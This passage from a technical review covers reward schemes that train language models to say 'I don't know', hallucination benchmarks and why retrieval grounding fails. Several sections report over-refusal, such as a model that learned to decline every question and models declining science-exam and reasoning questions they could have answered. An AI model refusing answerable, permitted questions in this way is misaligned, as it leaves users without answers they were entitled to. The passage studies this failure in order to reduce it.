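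The three-valued reward also fixes the confidence threshold for answering, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*. The reward matches the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the penalty for an error set at one point. A model with a probability *p* of being right averages 2*p* − 1 by answering and 0 by declining, so answering is better only when *p* is above 50%. Within a group, declining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The Boardwalk group favors "I don't know" even though it contains a right answer, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that any group with a right answer discourages declining.

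### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained two models with this reward on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. The table gives averages across all four collections when the models answered without documents.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right, wrong, declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1%, 53.1%, 14.8% | 22.7%, 61.4%, 15.9% |
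| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8%, 75.2%, 0% | 21.3%, 78.7%, 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9%, 33.5%, 46.6% | 9.8%, 11.3%, 78.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7%, 63.3%, 0% | 28.6%, 70.6%, 0.8% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31.0%, 20.5%, 48.5% | 18.6%, 12.9%, 68.5% |

TruthRL removed more than 60% of Llama's errors while lowering its accuracy by only one point. Qwen's accuracy fell by four points. The loss is larger when compared with the same kind of training using a two-valued reward, which raised accuracy. TruthRL's models scored 6 and 10 points lower in accuracy than the models trained with that reward.

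The models did best when they also received documents. On CRAG, Llama's right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, its errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24%. On a subset so hard that almost no method produced a right answer, the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong.

Raising the reward for declining to answer reduces errors, but each further error avoided means losing more right answers. In the same test, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it again, to 0.5, cut errors by another 3.6 points and right answers by another six.

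### When a model stops answering

Training with a fixed reward can also produce a model that declines every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same three-valued reward on Natural Questions, the collection of search queries. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model quickly began abstaining on every question. Every response in every group then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

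Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups outnumbered the others that affect how often the model abstains, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in them. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. In a group with one abstention and three errors, the abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each error has −0.58, whether abstaining scores 0 or −0.9.

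The 50% threshold suggests a second reason. Before training, the model got only 39% of these questions right. If it couldn't tell which ones it would get right, it would score highest by declining them all. Jha and colleagues' results with two small models on multiple-choice medical questions fit this explanation.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right, wrong, declined | Qwen 4B: right, wrong, declined |
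|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Granite originally got 47% of the questions right. As the threshold passed 47%, it went from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything, as one would expect of a model that can barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen changed gradually, so it must have been able to distinguish them to some extent. The test had only about 100 questions, but these differences are large.

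The opposite failure is also possible, where a model never learns to abstain. Granite almost never declined to answer open-ended mathematics problems before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Its right answers rose from 46% to 66%, and the other 34% were wrong. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to questions it had missed before applying reinforcement learning, it still got 34% wrong, but only 21% right.

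### KARL's remedy

KARL makes the reward depend on the group of responses. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the Boardwalk group, "I don't know" would earn −1 because one response gave the right answer, Oasis.

Training also has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a two-valued reward, under which a group of answers with none correct has no effect. This lets the model improve its recall before training pushes it harder to decline. The other half use KARL's own reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. When the researchers used the two-valued reward for every question in this stage, the model stopped declining and never relearned to do so. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward.

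On Natural Questions, KARL raised Llama's right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its errors from 55.3% to 16.7%. The fixed three-valued reward produced fewer of both, with 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. The KARL-trained model answers more often partly because its training penalizes declining whenever at least one response in a group is right. If the model is right one time in five, a group of eight responses has an 83% chance of including a right one. When they answered, the KARL model was right 72% of the time and the fixed-reward model 75%.

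Without the second stage, Gao and colleagues' model got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. Adding that stage cut wrong answers by about 15 percentage points, but it also cut right answers by about 8. This loss contradicts their claim that the stage turns errors into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy.

### Adjustable thresholds and stated confidence

TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, leaves the rewards alone and adjusts only the advantage of the abstentions:

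*adjustment = 1 − 2 × (right answers ÷ answers attempted)*

In the Boardwalk group, one of the three attempted answers is right, so the adjustment adds 1/3 to the advantage of declining. If every attempt were right, it would subtract 1. The seemingly simpler alternative of raising the reward for declining would also raise the group's average, which would weaken the push toward a rare right answer. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

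TIAR's gains were small. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises and missing details as well as unknown facts, it beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets and left accuracy almost unchanged. These results come from one training run per model. Reducing the adjustment to 30% of its strength made both abstention and accuracy much worse, so the method may be fragile.

Another 2026 proposal, which Pan and colleagues attribute to Wu and colleagues, lets the user choose the threshold *t* and sets the reward for declining to answer at 2*t* − 1. At a threshold of 75%, declining earns 0.5, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

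A reward can also ask for a confidence instead of a decision. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues have the model state how likely its answer is to be right, and score both together. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²*

If a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question and states 60% confidence, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 90%, the average falls to 0.27. The average is always highest when the model states the true probability, and more accurate answers score higher than less accurate ones. Users can then choose the confidence level below which answers are hidden, which could be higher in a hospital than at a pub quiz.

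A model with good judgment about when to decline may still state inaccurate confidence when it answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they should have been unable to answer or would probably find hard. The questions covered invented things, events after the models' training ended, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Overall honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Models that declined more often did not reliably state more accurate confidence when they did answer, although 14 models are too few to rule out a link. The test can't detect excessive caution, because a model that declined every question would get full marks for restraint.

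### Questions the model could have answered

Over-refusal is clearest when a model is tested on a new subject. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on Natural Questions, then tested it on biomedical questions and a multiple-choice science exam.

| Training | Biomedical: right, wrong, declined | Science exam: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8%, 43.9%, 0.3% | 81.7%, 18.0%, 0.3% |
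| R-Tuning | 27.9%, 6.5%, 65.6% | 10.3%, 1.9%, 87.8% |
| Two-valued reward | 66.0%, 34.0%, 0% | 82.4%, 17.6%, 0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 39.0%, 4.0%, 57.0% | 71.9%, 10.0%, 18.1% |
| KARL | 57.7%, 9.5%, 32.8% | 80.0%, 10.9%, 9.1% |

On the biomedical questions, the fixed reward cut errors by 40 points and right answers by 17, a trade many doctors might accept. On the science exam, it cut errors by 8 points and right answers by 10. The model could already answer most of that exam correctly, so it would have gotten many of the declined questions right. KARL cut errors on the exam by almost as much and right answers by less than 2 points.

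The habit of declining seems to carry over to new subjects more readily than the judgment about when to decline, though the habit doesn't carry over everywhere. With the fixed reward, Llama declined only 3% of school mathematics problems and solved slightly more of them than before. On a broader set of difficult reasoning tasks, it declined 28%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%.

### Errors that abstention cannot repair

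The two-valued reward raised accuracy on biomedical questions by 10 points, although the training contained only search queries. That training can't have taught the model many biomedical facts, so the model probably already knew most of the extra answers and became better at producing them. A reward for declining can hinder this improvement. If a model recalls a fact in one attempt out of four and gets it wrong in the others, the three-valued reward favors "I don't know", which is honest but doesn't fix the recall failure.

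This drawback may be greater in frontier models, because Calderon and colleagues found that these models have encoded most of the facts they fail to recall. Letting the model think before it answers may recover such a fact, whereas abstaining would withhold it.

Stored falsehoods persist through the training for a different reason. If a model is certain that cakes bake at 450°F, every response in the group gives that temperature and earns −1. Gao and colleagues note that a group with identical rewards doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning can still teach the model to answer that particular question with "I don't know". To decline questions about other stored falsehoods, the model would need an internal signal common to them, and Cheang and colleagues had little success when they tried to train refusals on errors that resemble memories. Training to abstain therefore mainly reduces guesses.

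### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis uses its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* to test whether commercial models guess or decline to answer. The benchmark began with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. In the original 2025 results, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

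The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)*

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Because the denominator excludes right answers, this is different from how often the model's answers are wrong. The table shows results for four imaginary models on 100 questions.

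| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 33% | 30 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 6% | 56 |
| C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% | 81 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 47% | 1 |

A low hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy. Models A and B have equal accuracy, and their hallucination rates correctly show that B is much better at declining to answer. But C has the worst rate even though its answers are usually right, and D has the same rate as B even though nearly half its answers are wrong. In the benchmark's first version, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

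Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Claude got 68% right and 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude would have a higher net score than Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

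A newer model can guess less often than its predecessor and still give more correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model may also know more, so its greater caution may still have kept it from giving some correct answers.

### Verbal hedging

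A model could also mark a guess with words such as "I think" or "might", which would warn the user without withholding the answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this without being told to. The study asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out the name Geronimo.

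Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Most of these unhedged answers were plain statements, and only 2% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Models hedged more often when they were wrong (25% of answers) than when they were right (11%), but wording only weakly indicated errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, and using the wording to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance.

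When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%. The models hedged wrong answers to the incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail in fewer than 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

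The study's instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The study included no commercial models. But the training methods above do little to encourage hedging. If The Smiths is the wrong answer, a judge that scores only right answers, errors and abstentions gives "It might be The Smiths" the same −1 as "The Smiths".

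## When does giving a model sources stop it from inventing?

A model that declines to name the band at the Boardwalk avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval grounding can supply one by finding documents relevant to the question and asking the model to answer from them. In-context editing does the same with a hand-picked document, a correction placed in the prompt.

A typical retrieval system cuts its documents into passages in advance and computes a vector for each one with an embedding model, a network that turns text into a vector. When a question arrives, the system computes a vector for it, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the prompt. The model can attend to these passages as it writes its answer. Web-based systems use a search engine instead, and in many of them the model's output determines when to search and what to search for.

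Giving the model a document doesn't change its weights, so whatever made it answer The Smiths is still there. The document has to outweigh that influence, and the process can also fail before that point.

| Failure | What happens with the Boardwalk question |
|---|---|
| The search misses the document | It returns pages about the boardwalk in Atlantic City |
| The document doesn't settle the question | It says only that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played |
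| The document is wrong | A fan page claims that The Smiths made their debut there |
| The model misreads or overrides the document | The page names Oasis, but the model answers The Smiths |

Better search can help when the source document is missing, vague or false, but not when the model has the right page in its prompt and still gets the answer wrong.

### Copying from the document and adding from memory

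*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why a model given an accurate, relevant document may still contradict it or go beyond it. Some attention heads, called copying heads, carry information from earlier tokens, including the document's, to the token being generated. Later feed-forward layers add knowledge stored in the model's parameters. In this account, a hallucination occurs when the copied information influences the answer too little and the stored knowledge influences it too much.

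The researchers measured both influences in Llama 2 7B, using responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. For each attention head, they took the 10% of document tokens that it attended to most and averaged their final vectors:

*external context score = cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's final vector*

For each feed-forward layer, they used the logit lens to convert the residual stream into vocabulary probabilities just before and just after the layer:

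*parametric knowledge score = divergence between the two sets of probabilities*

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for accurate responses than for hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). The late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. In these responses, the attention heads had mostly attended to the document, but the model lost that information as it wrote the answer.

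Both scores are rough, and Sun and colleagues describe them as intuitive proxies. For example, if a feed-forward layer changes the prediction to fix the grammar, this would count as parametric knowledge. They also tested cause and effect by adding noise to the copying heads' attention and amplifying the late feed-forward layers. These changes affected the probability of accurate responses much more than the same changes to other heads and layers. Accurate answers therefore depend on the balance between these parts, but this doesn't prove that an imbalance causes the errors models make without such interventions.

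When the model already knew the true answer, the copying heads made better use of the document and the feed-forward layers added less than in hallucinated responses. A document may therefore work best when the model already knows the answer. But the study compared known facts with errors, so it can't separate the effect of knowing a fact from that of answering correctly.

A detector combining the two scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 across three Llama models on the main dataset, only about 0.02 to 0.04 better than the best existing method for each model. On a second dataset, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.12.

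The proposed remedy changes the balance while the model writes. If the detector's score for a token passes a threshold, the method recalculates the logits:

*new logits = a × copying heads' contribution + b × late feed-forward layers' contribution + everything else*

Here *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the copying heads add 3 to the logit of Oasis and the feed-forward layers add 4 to that of The Smiths. If *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 0.7, the contributions become 3.9 and 2.8, which favors Oasis. GPT-4o compared answers written with and without this change, and its judgments suggested a modest reduction in hallucinations. The method relies on the document being right. If the page wrongly named The Smiths and the model's memory favored Oasis, the same change could cause an error.

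A later method, *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025), replaces both scores with ones from semantic entropy probes. Wang made the change because the original detector could give very different scores to two answers with the same meaning. The new version was 3% to 10% more accurate. But it no longer measures copying or added knowledge directly, so its accuracy does little to confirm the explanation behind the first method.

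### When memory and document disagree

A model should follow a document over its own memory only when the document is right. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the answers in the supporting documents. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one over 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

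This tendency to follow the document also makes retrieval useful. A model that relied more on its own answers would copy fewer errors from false documents, but it would also repeat outdated facts when a newer document corrected them.

Liang and colleagues produced the opposite failure, in which memorized information keeps a model from using the document it is given. They had trained some versions of the Qwen model to memorize five-digit codes from one fixed sentence pattern, and others from 53 varied ones. They also restricted the training to different parts of the model, then tested whether it could still read a code supplied in the prompt.

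| Part trained | One pattern: reads code in prompt | Varied patterns: recalls memorized code | Varied patterns: reads code in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights that choose where to look | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Attention weights that set what to carry over | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Models trained on one pattern never output the memorized code when the prompt gave a different one. Among models trained on varied patterns, those that recalled their codes perfectly could no longer read a code from the prompt, which Liang and colleagues call context deafness. When the prompt contradicted the memorized code, the first digit of the output matched the memorized code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit the match rate was close to chance. The entropy of the output stayed flat, so the model's confidence could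 not be used to detect these errors.

This is an extreme case because the training data included no examples of reading a code from the prompt, whereas chatbots get a lot of practice using supplied text. Still, varied statements of the same claim also made implanted false facts very persistent. A falsehood learned that way may be harder for a document to correct than one learned from a single repeated sentence.

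### When the document does not settle the question

A document can be accurate and on the right subject without containing the answer. In 2024, Hailey Joren and colleagues called a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Someone can judge this from the question and the documents without knowing the right answer, so a system can check it before the model replies.

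"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" found that the larger models it tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the documents they were given contained enough information to answer the question. When the documents didn't, these models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Smaller models often gave wrong answers or declined even when the documents were sufficient. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Irrelevant or incomplete text apparently made it more willing to answer.

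A model's behavior when a search fails can matter more than its accuracy when the search succeeds. Suppose a search finds sufficient documents for 80% of questions, and the model gets 5% of those wrong. Those errors add 4 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the model also answers wrongly on 66% of the remaining questions, that adds another 13 points. If it answers wrongly on only 10% of them, that adds 2.

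A document can be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question, so the relevance check in He and colleagues' alternative to model editing isn't enough. For example, a page that describes the Boardwalk as a Manchester club would pass a relevance check but fail a sufficiency check.

Yet discarding every insufficient document would also lose some right answers. Joren and colleagues found cases where incomplete text helped a model answer a question it otherwise got wrong. The Manchester page might help a model recall Oasis, much as listing the earlier kings of Nepal helped Gemini name the tenth. It might also make the model more likely to answer with The Smiths, another Manchester band.

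Joren and colleagues therefore used the sufficiency check together with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%. Training can also teach a model to decline when documents don't help. Wei and colleagues trained Llama to do this and cut the errors it made when given documents by more than half.

### Legal research tools

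Legal research is a demanding test of retrieval, because the sources are authoritative and a false citation can get a lawyer into trouble. In *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although some of the marketing had suggested they were free of hallucinations. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse.

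Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. One of their questions asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court decision that established a right to same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but one of the tools accepted the false premise. A database of real rulings doesn't help if the model starts from the user's mistake.

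Those products date from 2024, but the questions are still in use. They make up 200 of the 250 legal questions in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tests general-purpose models with and without web search.

### HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in coding, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system selects up to five claims from each answer, finds the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs.

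A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model attributed to it. For example, one answer cited a real paper on SimpleQA, with correct details, but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed this error.

The table shows the share of claims that failed in the two models tested both ways. For coding, it shows the share of whole answers that used a package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

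| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking: no search → search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on coding.

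On research questions, search mostly solved the problem of finding a real source, but the models still often failed to use it accurately. Wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Claims that the source didn't support also fell, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, compared with 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude.

Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason models still invent details is that they cannot read some of the papers they find. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model may have seen only a title and a short extract and filled in the details itself. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing pages that are easier to read.

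A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure how often the models said something false. Requiring a citation from a model that can't search also encourages it to invent one. The judge made some mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time about the reference but 87.9% about the content. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 30% to 50%.

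Errors can also accumulate over a longer conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in legal cases but fell in coding, probably because the follow-up coding questions were narrower.

### When the answer is in the table

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, removed the search problem by giving models data that contained the answer. The data came from tables and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between two things. A model reads text in sequence, so the researchers rewrote each link as a short line, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and each table cell in a similar form.

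They took two measurements from Llama 2 7B. The first was how far its attention concentrated on the core entries, which directly connect the question to the right answer, rather than on the surrounding entries. The second was how closely the model's internal vectors for its answer resembled those for the relevant entries. They split each measurement at its midpoint, which gave four groups with the following error rates.

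| Attention | Answer's similarity to the evidence | One link needed | Two links needed | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Concentrated | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Spread out | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Concentrated | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that low similarity is the more consistent sign of an error, and that the model drifts from the evidence back to its parametric knowledge. A low-similarity group does have the highest error rate in each column. But attention mattered more on questions that needed two links, where both groups with concentrated attention had more errors than both groups with spread-out attention. The similarity measure also shows only how far an answer is from the evidence, not whether it came from memory.

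The kind of data made a much bigger difference than either measurement. The model got over 80% of the table questions wrong in every group. The researchers counted any answer that didn't sufficiently match the correct one as a hallucination, but many of these questions require counting or comparing cells, so some of the errors are probably reasoning mistakes rather than inventions.

A detector trained on the two measurements reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama and 0.85 for a Qwen model, well ahead of methods based on confidence or on the meaning of the answers. However, the researchers used the right answer to identify the core entries, which both measurements depend on, so the detector as described can't check an answer when nobody knows the correct one. The study is also observational, and it covers models of up to about 7 billion weights, so larger models may read tables much better.

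### The errors that a source repairs

Retrieval works best for short facts that someone has published clearly. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5 in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which used different settings. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so the result with search is close to the maximum. The gain must include both facts the model had never learned and facts it had learned but couldn't recall. A good document supplies the answer in either case, so the user doesn't need to know which problem the model had.

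Another benchmark tests memory, search and the use of supplied text separately. The Hacks/Hackers article *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports the scores.

| Model | From memory | With web search | Keeping to a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

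The columns use different questions, so the differences between them don't measure the benefit of search. But the models differed by 46 points when answering from memory and by only 11 with search, which suggests that search largely makes up for gaps in what a model can recall. None of them scored above 70% at keeping to a supplied document, and Gemini's much better memory gave it no advantage there. The benefit of search can also be small. In a test Wang cites, search lowered DeepSeek-V3's hallucination rate from 29.7% to 24.7%.

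Retrieval also works well for correcting outdated facts. The old answer may be deeply stored in the model, but a more recent document can show that the answer has changed, and updating a collection of documents is easier than retraining a model. Popular misconceptions are harder to correct because a search can return pages that repeat them.

A model that decides when to search must also detect when it needs to. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. Obscure items probably appear in the training text a few times, enough to prompt a guess. A model might therefore skip the search for facts it has only partly learned. Searching for every factual question would avoid this but take more time and computation.

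Search does not remove a model's tendency to answer beyond the evidence. If a page says only that Oasis played at the Boardwalk in 1991 and the user asks which song they played first, a model may still name one. A citation lets the user check such a claim, but checking is slow. The two people who tested HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim.
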